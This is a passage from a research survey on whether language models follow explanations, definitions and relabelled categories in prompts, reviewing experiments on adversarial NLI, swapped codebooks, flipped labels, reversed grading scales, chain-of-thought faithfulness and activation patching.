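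### Overlap, negation and length in adversarial tests

Si and colleagues tried to steer models towards surface features such as word overlap, while related work uses explanations to steer models away from them. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models on eight adversarial datasets. These include HANS, which contains sentence pairs with misleading word overlap; NaN, which tests negation; and a set of stress tests with misleading overlap, negation words, spelling errors and long meaningless additions to the first sentence.

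The prompts had eight demonstrations from ordinary data. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after seeing one human example for each label. The table gives percentage accuracy without and with these explanations. SNLI is an ordinary inference dataset.

| Model | SNLI | HANS | NaN | Stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 → 61.8 | 54.0 → 58.2 | 55.0 → 62.4 | 44.4 → 55.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.1 → 74.2 | 71.0 → 77.4 | 65.7 → 67.7 | 60.5 → 69.3 |
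| Vicuna 30B | 65.2 → 65.0 | 69.4 → 74.5 | 61.4 → 66.3 | 58.7 → 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3 → 74.2 | 65.7 → 73.3 | 61.5 → 65.9 | 58.8 → 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.9 → 75.5 | 72.4 → 76.0 | 70.0 → 73.1 | 62.1 → 73.3 |

Human explanations were less reliable and raised the average across the datasets for only two of the five models. He et al. also tested whether the extra sentences alone could explain the gains. With GPT-3.5-turbo, swapping ChatGPT's explanations between demonstrations, or using unrelated human ones, lowered accuracy well below that of prompts with no explanations. The gains therefore depended on explanations that matched their examples.

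A rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the explanations made the models use meaning instead of overlap, because it could also come from a model dropping a shortcut without replacing it. This probably happened with davinci, one of the GPT-3 models. Explanations that named entailment lowered its agreement with word overlap by 14 points and raised its agreement with entailment by the same amount, to 44.5%. That would look like an improvement on an adversarial test, even though the model was still doing no better than guessing.

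Accuracy on ordinary data helps to tell these cases apart. A shortcut such as overlap often gives the right answer on such data, so a model that merely stopped using it should become less accurate. In He and colleagues' results, four of the five models improved on SNLI as well as on HANS, and Vicuna's SNLI score hardly changed. This suggests that the models got better at judging entailment in general, but not necessarily that they relied less on overlap, because a model can become more accurate on both kinds of data while still using overlap in doubtful cases.

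The newer results are more mixed. Honda and Oka found that adding one explanation to each demonstration raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 73.1% to 78.3% on HANS but lowered it from 87.2% to 84.7% on SNLI, as would happen if the model stopped using a shortcut that helps on SNLI. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly on both. Honda and Oka suggest that following the patterns in the demonstrations works well on ordinary data, and that generated explanations may interfere with this.

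Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) report more direct evidence that models drop shortcuts in *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI. Is this true?* They found that some individual words strongly predicted the correct answer when a model gave only labels, but became uninformative when it also had to write explanations. This finding doesn't show which feature the model used instead.

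These explanations gave reasons why a particular sentence did or didn't follow from another. None of them told the model to use or avoid overlap, negation or length. The results support the idea that a fitting explanation can make a model rely less on a shortcut, but they can't show whether a model follows a surface feature when an explanation names it.

### Controls for a templated explanation

To test templates the same way, a researcher would keep the texts and digits of the underspecified demonstrations and change only the sentence between them. The measure would still be agreement with length on the disambiguating items. Each control below rules something out only if it does not reproduce the real template's effect.

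| Control for the length template | What it keeps | What its failure would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble the words of each sentence | Length and vocabulary | That extra text containing words such as "shorter" is enough |
| Use a true but irrelevant sentence, such as "The review is in English" | The format, and a sentence before the digit | That writing any sentence first causes the shift |
| Use a template from another task, such as one about the first word of a question | The form of a stated rule | That any sentence that sounds like a rule causes the shift |
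| Swap "shorter" and "longer" in half of the demonstrations for each digit | The name of the feature | That naming length is enough without giving its correct value |
| Remove the explanations and ask for a reason before the digit | The opportunity to reason | That the model would choose length if it reasoned first |

Swapping explanations needs more care here than in the other experiments because the GPT-3 templates have only two sentences per feature. Exchanging the explanations of two short reviews therefore changes nothing, and reversing every explanation creates a consistent new rule in which "longer" goes with "1". A model that followed the explanations closely could then judge the test review correctly, apply the reversed rule and give the digit that doesn't match its length. Reversing half of the sentences for each digit avoids this problem, because neither "shorter" nor "longer"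 then predicts the digit, while the actual lengths of the reviews still do.

The researcher should also compare every control with the baseline, because damaged explanations can themselves do harm. In several of the experiments above, accuracy was lower with mismatched explanations than with none. If a scrambled template merely confused the model, a low score would again rise towards 50%.

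## Experiments that set a stated rule against prior associations

The digit "1" has no strong meaning of its own, so a template that ties it to short reviews is unlikely to contradict anything a model has learned about the digit. A harder test uses labels that already have a meaning and gives them definitions that conflict with it. The model's answer then shows whether it followed the prompt or the associations it learned in training.

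### A definition attached to the wrong label

Suppose a city council sorts residents' messages into two categories, noise and rubbish, and a researcher swaps the definitions:

```
NOISE: The message is about waste that nobody has collected.
RUBBISH: The message is about loud sounds.

Message: The bins on Elm Street have been full for two weeks.
Label:
```

A model that follows the definitions answers "NOISE", and one that goes by the usual meaning of the words answers "RUBBISH". If the definitions were the right way round, both models would answer "RUBBISH", so their accuracy would be the same.

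Political scientists usually classify texts with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for difficult cases. Different projects can define the same word differently. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another coding scheme, CAMEO, excludes them. A model that ignored both definitions and applied the meaning of "protest" it learned in training would produce similar counts for the two schemes, and its output would not show the mistake.

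### Ten reassigned codebooks

The most thorough test of this kind is an audit by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* They took three datasets that Halterman and Keith had prepared: news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. For each one they made ten altered codebooks, in which every definition had moved to a different label. The definitions kept their wording, including any clarifications and examples. Mistral-7B then labelled 1,000 texts per dataset with each codebook and no demonstrations. The table gives the average share of its answers, in per cent:

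| Dataset | Labels in the codebook | Matches the reassigned definition | Matches the original label | Some other label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Violence | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

The definitions had only a small influence on the model. On all three datasets, it kept the original label more often than it followed the definition. Some of its matches with the definitions were probably chance, because a model that ignored them would still have chosen the reassigned label by mistake about 6%, 7% and 1% of the time, as that label is one of seven, eleven or 48 wrong ones.

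The violence data show that a model can fail to follow a definition without ignoring it. With the correct codebook, Mistral had a weighted F1 of 0.545. Weighted F1 is a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms in each category. With the reassigned codebooks, only 21% of Mistral's answers matched the original labels. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the new definitions changed many answers that had been correct. Most of those answers must have moved to a category that was neither the original label nor the reassigned one.

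Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, did somewhat better in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one reassignment. It followed the new definition on 24.5% of the protest reports and 24.5% of the violence reports, but kept the original label on 57% and 45%, respectively. On the manifestos, it never followed the new definition and kept the original label on 49.5% of sentences.

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning would help. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on the human labels for each dataset, then repeated the audit with the same texts and codebooks. All six fine-tuned models improved under the normal codebook. Under the reassigned codebooks, their agreement with the original labels rose in every case, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the definitions fell by three or four points for both models on the protest data and rose clearly in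 only one case, by two points.

One would expect this result from underspecified training data. The usual meaning of a label and its written definition gave the same answer for nearly every training text, so the training couldn't teach a model to prefer the definition. Training on codebooks with many different reassignments might help, since Tamkin and colleagues' fine-tuning of davinci helped only when both features varied. Mishra and colleagues did not try this training.

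### When the demonstrations contradict the definitions

The audit used no demonstrations, but a templated explanation always comes with one. Mishra and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with demonstrations. For each test item, they used the most similar texts from the training data as demonstrations, with 8 for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. They then swapped only two labels per dataset, such as "protest" and "rally", in the definitions, the demonstrations or both, and left the texts in the prompt unchanged.

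The table gives weighted F1 on the test data, measured against the original labels in the first two score columns and against the exchanged labels in the last two.

| Model and dataset | Nothing exchanged | Only demonstrations exchanged | Only definitions exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.677 | 0.515 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| Mistral-7B, violence | 0.774 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
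| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, protests | 0.639 | 0.566 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, violence | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, manifestos | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.433 | 0.563 |

The protest rows are the most informative, because the two exchanged labels cover about 87% of those texts, compared with 51% for violence and 18% for manifestos. When protests were defined as rallies but the labelled examples in the prompt still used the old labels, Mistral scored 0.221. Relabelling the same examples to match the definitions raised the score to 0.567. In a version where every definition moved to a new label, relabelling the examples to match raised Mistral's average scores from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

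Demonstrations could even undo a definition's effect. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.562 with the exchanged definitions for violence and no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations with the old labels lowered the score to 0.392, while adding the same demonstrations with new labels raised it to 0.793.

The high scores in the last column don't prove that the models followed the definitions, since a model could reach them by copying labels from similar demonstrations. Mishra and colleagues measured how well copying works under the original labels by predicting the most common label among the retrieved demonstrations, without a language model. On violence and manifestos, this method achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral got from the demonstrations.

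Prompts that swapped two labels only in the demonstrations give better evidence that definitions matter. The researchers counted how many of the texts a model had assigned to one of these labels before the swap it then assigned to the other. On manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B changed 71% of its answers this way when the prompt contained only the relabelled demonstrations, and 9% when it also contained the original codebook. The codebook reduced the figure from 69% to 20% for protests, but only from 89% to 79% for violence. The codebook also listed the valid labels, which may account for part of the effect.

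Si and colleagues meant their explanations to agree with their demonstrations, as the definitions did when Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions and demonstrations together. The large shifts in GPT-3's labels are therefore evidence about rules that the demonstrations support. The shifts would probably have been much smaller if the demonstrations had contradicted the explanations. The mismatched negation template may be an accidental example of this.

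In the GPT-3 design, a shift is easier to credit to the explanations than in the matched condition, because the underspecified demonstrations don't identify the feature. In the matched condition, a model can infer the new labels from the exchanged demonstrations alone, so the definitions may add little.

### Generic labels and invented words

A low score with swapped definitions could mean that a model can't apply definitions at all. Replacing the familiar label names with meaningless ones tests this, because the model can then learn what the labels mean only from the definitions.

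Halterman and Keith included both changes in a set of tests for codebooks. One test replaced each name with a generic label such as "LABEL_1", and another shuffled the real names among the definitions. Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did worse with both changes on the Pakistani violence data. A third test kept the names but added a note to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should reject the category only when both additions are present, so they required correct answers in all four combinations of including or omitting each addition. Both models did poorly. This failure is harder to attribute to a confusing label, because the category kept its normal name and most of its normal meaning.

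Mistral's answers showed similar problems. The model labelled one article "rally", a word that appeared in its first sentence, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. It also put a sentence about education funding under welfare, which the codebook expressly forbids.

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) compares generic and swapped category names in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models classified reports of political events into 15 categories, such as "threaten" and "protest". With the normal codebooks, they were right about 61% to 62% of the time. With generic names, their weighted F1 was 0.52 to 0.57, depending on how detailed the codebook was. With swapped names, it fell to between 0.08 and 0.11. The models could therefore use the definitions reasonably well when the names had no meaning of their own. However, the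 gap may exaggerate the influence of familiar names, because the instructions and some definitions still contained the original names, so parts of the swapped prompt contradicted each other.

Mishra and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, at least for protests. When the definitions contradicted the demonstrations, replacing the two familiar names with neutral identifiers raised Mistral's score from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.279 to 0.454. For violence, the replacement raised both scores by only about 0.03, so the contradictory demonstrations were probably the main obstacle there.

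An earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023), avoided that complication by using definitions alone. Models sorted sentences from chemistry papers into five categories, such as "method" and "result", and sentences from company reports into six kinds of capital. Fonseca and Cohen scored every answer against the original labels, so a model that followed swapped definitions would become less accurate. Swapping the definitions hardly changed the accuracy of Llama 2 7B and 13B, but lowered that of Llama 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Falcon-180B behaved like the small models, so size alone wasn't enough to make a model follow the definitions.

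They also varied the number of swapped definitions. For the scientific categories, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.73 for GPT-3.5 but only −0.10 for Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-3.5 followed some swaps much more often than others, which an average over many swaps can hide. It labelled sentences about natural capital "manufactured" about 90% of the time when the definitions required it, but labelled results "conclusion" only 7% of the time.

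The largest models did about as well with invented labels, such as "Snizzlewump" and "Wobblequark", as with the real names if each label had a definition. When the researchers removed the definitions, GPT-3.5 declined to label more than half of the sentences, while the open models always answered with one of the invented labels. The labels evidently carried no information about the categories, so the earlier success must have come from the definitions.

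### Flipped labels and the size of the model

Much of this work responds to an experiment that used demonstrations instead of definitions. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". They used 16 demonstrations per class and scored answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the reversal perfectly would score 0%.

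Averaged over several two-label tasks, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% with correct demonstrations to 22.5% with fully reversed ones. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers. The original GPT-3 models, including davinci, fell to about chance but not below it. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the meaning of labels emerges with scale. They also tested Google's PaLM models with and without instruction tuning. With reversed labels, accuracy fell as low as 31% without the tuning but never clearly below 50% with it. Yet the instruction-tuned models learned better when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning seems to have made the models better at learning from demonstrations but also more reliant on the normal meanings of words.

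Later results cast doubt on a simple model-size threshold. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models (1 to 12 billion parameters) on prompts with up to eight demonstrations. With reversed sentiment labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave the reversed answer about 52% of the time, the same as guessing. The model no longer followed the labels' usual meanings, but it hadn't adopted the reversed ones.

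Krishna Kumar draws the stronger conclusion that small models cannot flip their labels, partly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed label, which no answer can do, so even a model that learned the reversal perfectly would score zero.

There is also evidence that small models can sometimes learn a reversal. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned changed labels when the demonstrations used them consistently, on tasks where the answer depends on the text in the prompt. The task and the number of demonstrations may matter as much as model size.

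### Why a swapped name is harder than a named feature

These results don't imply that a model would ignore an explanation that names length, because a swapped codebook also requires the model to call things by the wrong name. The correct name may even appear in the text that the model has to label. In Bayesian terms, the labels' familiar meanings give the swapped rule very low prior odds. When the labels are "0" and "1", an explanation that names length competes with the model's preference for sentiment, but no label has to contradict its usual meaning. Si and colleagues used the associations of meaningful label words to support the intended feature, by giving each class a name that fitted it.

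A swapped codebook also looks like a mistake. A person who read that "RUBBISH" means loud sounds might reasonably assume that someone had mixed up two lines, and would correct the error. Mishra and colleagues asked the model to read the definitions carefully, but in their published prompt they did not tell it that odd definitions were deliberate. Some answers counted as failures could therefore be sensible guesses about what the author meant. Adding a sentence saying that the labels have unusual meanings would test this.

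The format also differs, because a template leads the model to write the feature's value before the digit, while the audited models had to give the label immediately. He, Brandt and colleagues found that, with the same detailed codebook, asking models of that size for step-by-step reasoning raised the swapped-name score only a little, from 0.08 to 0.15.

Models follow a definition more readily when it conflicts less with their prior associations. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V3, on datasets of toxic comments. They kept the label but took its definition from a dataset with a different standard. The models clearly used these definitions. Narrow definitions, which required an attack on a protected group, made them label too few comments as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The broadest definition, which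 covered any disruptive behaviour in online games, made them label too many, by 13 points.

The models were harder to correct on individual comments. When a model had mislabelled a comment without guidance, giving it the right definition, examples or both corrected the error only 34.8% of the time. Larger models were not reliably easier to correct. The rate was 44.2% for Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights, and 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. If some of the human labels are wrong or don't fit the definition, these figures understate how well the models follow definitions, because a model that followed the definition would count as uncorrected.

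### Newer models and reversed scales

No published test of swapped definitions appears to cover a frontier model from 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests of models that grade other models' answers. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the grading scale so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst grade. They converted the resulting grades back to the normal scale and checked how many matched the grades the model had given on that scale. Because models don't always repeat their own grades, they also ran the normal scale twice and used the agreement between those runs as the baseline.

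On a benchmark of summaries, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 gave the equivalent grade on a reversed scale 81.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% agreement when it repeated the normal scale. The difference was about four percentage points or less on four of the five benchmarks, and 15.5 on the fifth, which used a ten-point scale. Gemma 4 31B's agreement fell by between 12 and 33 percentage points. Both models therefore followed the stated meaning of the numbers most of the time, even though higher grades usually mean better work. That association is probably much weaker than the one between a word like "protest" and its usual meaning, so the result can't show what gpt-5.4 would do with a swapped codebook.

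Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker grader, did far worse when the criterion changed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the criteria for grading medical answers, and the grader changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another. Not every verdict should have changed, because an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". But the grader also did poorly when the criterion stayed the same and a bad answer replaced a good one, reversing its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of pairs.

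## Intervening between the text and the label

A templated prompt leads the model to write a sentence about the test review, such as "The review is shorter than 40 words", and then a digit as the label. The sentence, the digit or both can be wrong, but h-accuracy measures only whether the digit is correct. To find out what produced a label, researchers can change the sentence, or the activations behind it, without changing the review.

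### One score for two links

Let a be the probability that the model's sentence is true of the review, and b the probability that its digit matches the sentence. The digit agrees with length when both links hold, and also when both fail:

```
agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)
```

Suppose a is 0.60 and b is 0.95. Out of 1,000 test reviews, the model describes 600 correctly and gives the matching digit for 570 of them. It describes the other 400 wrongly, and for 20 of these it gives a digit that doesn't match its description but is correct for the review's length. The agreement is 59%, even though the digits nearly always follow from what the model wrote.

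A model with a = 0.95 and b = 0.60 would also score 59%. It would judge length well but often contradict its own sentence. Teaching a model to count words would help only if a is the low number.

The formula can also be written like this:

```
2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)
```

Each bracket is 1 for a perfect link and 0 for guessing, so one weak link limits the score even if the other is perfect. If a and b are both above one half, neither can be lower than the agreement. Text-davinci-002 labelled 96.4% of comments by length, so both links must have held at least 96.4% of the time. Its 57.4% on reviews is much less informative, because either link could have been perfect and the other barely better than guessing, or both could have held about 69% of the time. For punctuation, where it scored 49.5%, at least one link was close to chance.

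These estimates assume that b is the same for true and false sentences, which is doubtful on disambiguating items. A false sentence about length points to the digit that sentiment favours, and a true one points to the other digit, so a model that still leans towards sentiment should match its false sentences more often than its true ones. If it matched 90% of its true sentences and all of its false ones, with a still at 0.60, the agreement would be 54%. The formula would give 59%, using the overall match rate of 94% as b.

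Si and colleagues published neither rate, and even a high match rate wouldn't prove that the sentence influenced the digit, since they could both depend on the same reading of the text. In Ye and Durrett's predict-then-explain prompts, nearly all of InstructGPT's explanations on the synthetic task supported an answer that the model had already given.

### Forcing the opposite sentence

To test whether the sentence affects the digit, a researcher can write the sentence for the model and let it add only the digit. In this example, the sentence is false and the review is favourable and short:

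```
Input: Warm, funny and beautifully acted. Label: The review is longer than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is
```

Sentiment and length both give "1", so a model that answers "0" is probably following the sentence. A disambiguating item such as "Dull from start to finish" would be harder to interpret, because the false sentence and sentiment both point to "0". A model that detected the error and used sentiment instead would give the same answer as one that followed the sentence.

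The forced text has to stop before the digit. If it included "the answer is 0" and the researcher then asked for the label, the model could just repeat the "0".

Copying can explain a flip even when the forced text leaves out the digit. In eight of the sixteen demonstrations, "longer than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is" comes before "0", and the model can continue that string without using the review. Suppose a model can't judge length and picks one of the two sentences at random, but always completes it with the digit that follows it in the demonstrations. Every forced sentence would flip its label as expected, so b would be 1, even though its unforced labels would agree with length only half the time.

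If the model uses the review's length, it does so when choosing between "shorter" and "longer". Testing this requires changing the review, for example by adding neutral words until it passes 40 words, and checking whether the model's sentence changes too.

Paraphrasing the forced sentence would at least separate the effect of its meaning from that of its wording. If "This one runs well past forty words" also leads the model to output "0", the model isn't just continuing a string from the demonstrations.

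*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) examines the copying problem in models that choose movements from images and instructions. Replacing a model's written reasoning with a fixed text changed its decisions, but the model might have copied a phrase such as "turn right". The researchers therefore added a test that kept the reasoning plausible and reversed only the direction in its conclusion. The edited text is less strange, but the test doesn't fully rule out copying, because a model that copies the direction would still change its decision.

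### Explanations that look right and don't help

Writing the explanations was the weak point of an earlier experiment with templated explanations. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, wrote explanation templates for HANS, whose sentence pairs also come from templates. For the pair "The psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist" and "The psychologist saw the essayist", the explanation is "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist".

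Zhou and Tan fine-tuned BERT, an older and much smaller language model, instead of prompting a large one. They trained one model to write explanations and another to predict the label from the two sentences and the explanation. They used 1 to 16 training examples per template.

The generated explanations closely resembled the true ones. Zhou and Tan compared them using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. With 16 examples per template and familiar vocabulary, the generated explanations scored above 90 on familiar templates and above 60 on new ones. But predictions were consistently less accurate with these explanations added than with the two sentences alone. Supplying the true explanations at test time greatly increased accuracy.

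When the test sentences used new words, 99% of the explanations BERT generated named a person or place that wasn't in the input. For a pair of sentences about chaplains, a singer and an author, BERT wrote about psychologists, a musician and strategists. Fine-tuning BERT on e-SNLI beforehand reduced the rate to about 60%.

The classifier may have gained from true explanations without following their reasoning. The phrase "we do not know" appeared only in explanations for non-entailment, so the classifier could have taken the label from the phrase. Zhou and Tan report that the phrase never appeared where it didn't belong in the generated explanations, but it does in at least two of the examples they print.

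In the GPT-3 templates, each sentence always goes with the same digit, so the sentence determines the label. Supplying the correct sentence for every test review would raise agreement with length even in a model that can't judge length.

### False explanations and contradictory answers

Ye and Durrett give an example of each link failing in InstructGPT. When asked how many chapters a manga had, the model wrote 64 in its explanation, a figure the passage gave for a different series, and answered 64. The explanation was false, but the answer followed from it. When asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, the model correctly wrote that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then answered that Atzerodt was older.

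They measured both kinds of failure on their synthetic task. This table gives the results for explain-then-predict prompts, in per cent:

| Model | Explanation agrees with the passage | Explanation supports the answer | Answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 77.2 | 47.2 | 30.0 |
| davinci | 59.2 | 64.8 | 46.8 |
| InstructGPT | 72.8 | 64.8 | 58.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 86.0 |

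The first two columns of figures correspond roughly to a and b, but the formula above doesn't apply because the questions have more than two possible answers. The table includes both models that Si and colleagues used, and davinci was much weaker on both measures. Its mixed results with templates could therefore have come from either link, although a template's fixed sentence is easier to write and follow than these explanations were.

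The OPT figures also show why it is risky to treat the links as independent. If they were independent, about 36% of OPT's explanations would have both agreed with the passage and supported the answer. Answers with such explanations should be correct, but only 30% of OPT's answers were. So OPT's accurate explanations must have supported its answers less often than its inaccurate ones did.

### Editing longer reasoning

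In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran similar tests on reasoning of several sentences, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. The model's answer after its full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

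They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four. When they changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2% and chose a wrong option. Inserting mistakes and cutting the reasoning short changed the most answers on largely the same tasks.

Two other edits tested whether something besides the content of the reasoning produced the gain in accuracy. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave no improvement over answering directly, so extra computation alone didn't explain the gain. In the other edit, the researchers reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model write the rest. This hardly changed accuracy, which suggests the exact phrasing didn't carry hidden information. They didn't reword all of the reasoning because the model almost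 always stated its answer near the end, so the reworded version would have trivially produced the same answer.

On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues describe the smaller model's reasoning as more faithful, but they also say that reasoning can affect an answer without being faithful. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text may still leave out some of what the model did.

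An unchanged answer can also be misleading. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step in a chain of reasoning rarely had a meaningful effect, which it attributes to redundancy, since the model could still recover the answer from other steps. A template has only one sentence, but the review remains in the prompt, so the model can ignore a false sentence and judge the length again.

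### Edited words against replaced activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching on the same steps. The prompts contained facts about invented words, in the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts and write down the word it reached at each step. For every step, the researchers worked out in advance which final answer would follow if that step had produced a different word.

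The text test replaced the word in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The activation test kept the word but replaced the activations at its position with those from a run in which the step had produced the other word. A flip counted only if the model gave the predicted answer. This is stricter than counting any change, since confusing the model could change its answer but would be unlikely to produce that particular word.

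Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases after text edits and 76.9% after activation patching. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced that answer in 11.3% of cases. Among matched items, the answer flipped on 111 only after the text edit and on 14 only after patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps, because a model can reread the edited text.

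That may be right, but some of the gap may come from patching itself, which could understate the dependence. The model needed the original fact in the prompt for its answer, yet when the researchers patched that fact, the answer flipped only 83% of the time, less often than after text edits. The patches also lost information when the two words had different lengths.

Copying could matter here too, because in the last step of a chain the replaced word is the predicted answer, so the model only has to repeat it. Last steps make up half of the steps in two-fact chains but a sixth of those in six-fact chains. The gap between the tests was also larger for two-fact chains (20.2 points) than for six-fact chains (6.6 points). Results for each step position would help show how much copying contributed.

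Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its stated steps than the larger Qwen3-4B. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases for two-fact chains but only 29.7% for six-fact chains in Qwen3-1.7B, while the rate for Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. This compares only two small models on an artificial task, so it doesn't establish a general trend with size.

### Interchange interventions and a price range

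Researchers can also use patching to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a model follows. In an interchange intervention, the researcher patches activations from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The researcher then makes the same swap in the hypothesised algorithm by giving one of its variables the value it takes on the source input. If the hypothesis is right, the model and the algorithm should produce the same output. Unlike the activation steering that Bigelow and colleagues studied, this method inserts only values that the model produced on some input.

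*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and Alpaca had to answer "Yes" if the amount was within the range and "No" otherwise. One hypothesis was that Alpaca computes two yes/no variables: whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit.

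Suppose the base has a range of $2 to $6 and an amount of $7. The amount passes the lower check but fails the upper one, so the answer is "No". The source has a range of $3 to $8 and an amount of $5, which passes both. Giving the base the source's result for the upper check should change the answer to "Yes".

The difficulty is finding these variables among the model's activations, because each could be spread over many neurons. Wu and colleagues' method, Boundless DAS (short for distributed alignment search), learns a rotation of the activation vector and selects some of the rotated coordinates for each variable. It then swaps only those coordinates:

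```
h_new = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source]
```

Here h_base and h_source are the activation vectors from the two runs, and R is the rotation. The vector m has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep, and "∘" multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts R and m so that the model's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction as often as possible.

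Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms. All of them solve the task perfectly, so correct answers can't distinguish them. The table gives the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm agreed, at the best location in the network:

| Hypothesised variables | Agreement | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Above the lower limit, and below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
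| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range as a single variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Alpaca got 85% of the original questions right, so the limit checks matched its behaviour about as well as one could expect. The hypothesis with only the lower limit scored slightly higher, but this doesn't count against the upper check, because that hypothesis is a less detailed version of the one with two variables.

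A method that learns where to intervene might find a pattern by chance. When the researchers applied such a method to an untrained network, agreement reached 69% at some positions but fell to zero when they changed the prompts. In Alpaca, the location learned for the lower limit worked equally well with a new price range. For both limits together, agreement was still 83% after they added irrelevant text or changed the answers to "True" and "False".

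This is good evidence that a model can turn a rule in its prompt into something like an internal yes/no variable. Judging whether a price is below $8 also resembles judging whether a review is under 40 words. But the price prompts had no competing feature such as sentiment, and Alpaca answered without writing an explanation first.

### When the answer becomes a label word

In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) used interchange interventions on few-shot prompts with irrelevant label words. They proposed that a model first works out the answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then converts it into one of those words.

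To test this, they ran a model on an inference item with the labels "true" and "false", and on a different item with "cat" and "dog" as the labels for the same two classes. Suppose the model answered "true" and "dog". They took the activation at the last position of the "true" run and inserted it at the same layer of the "dog" run. If the activation carried only the class, not the label word, the second run should output "cat", which neither run had produced.

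In Gemma 7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". In layers 18 to 20, nearly all sets of label words produced the predicted word at least 70% of the time. In later layers, the output was increasingly "true", so the inserted activation already contained the original label word. Tao and colleagues found similar patterns in three other models with up to 70 billion weights, and in sentiment and topic classification.

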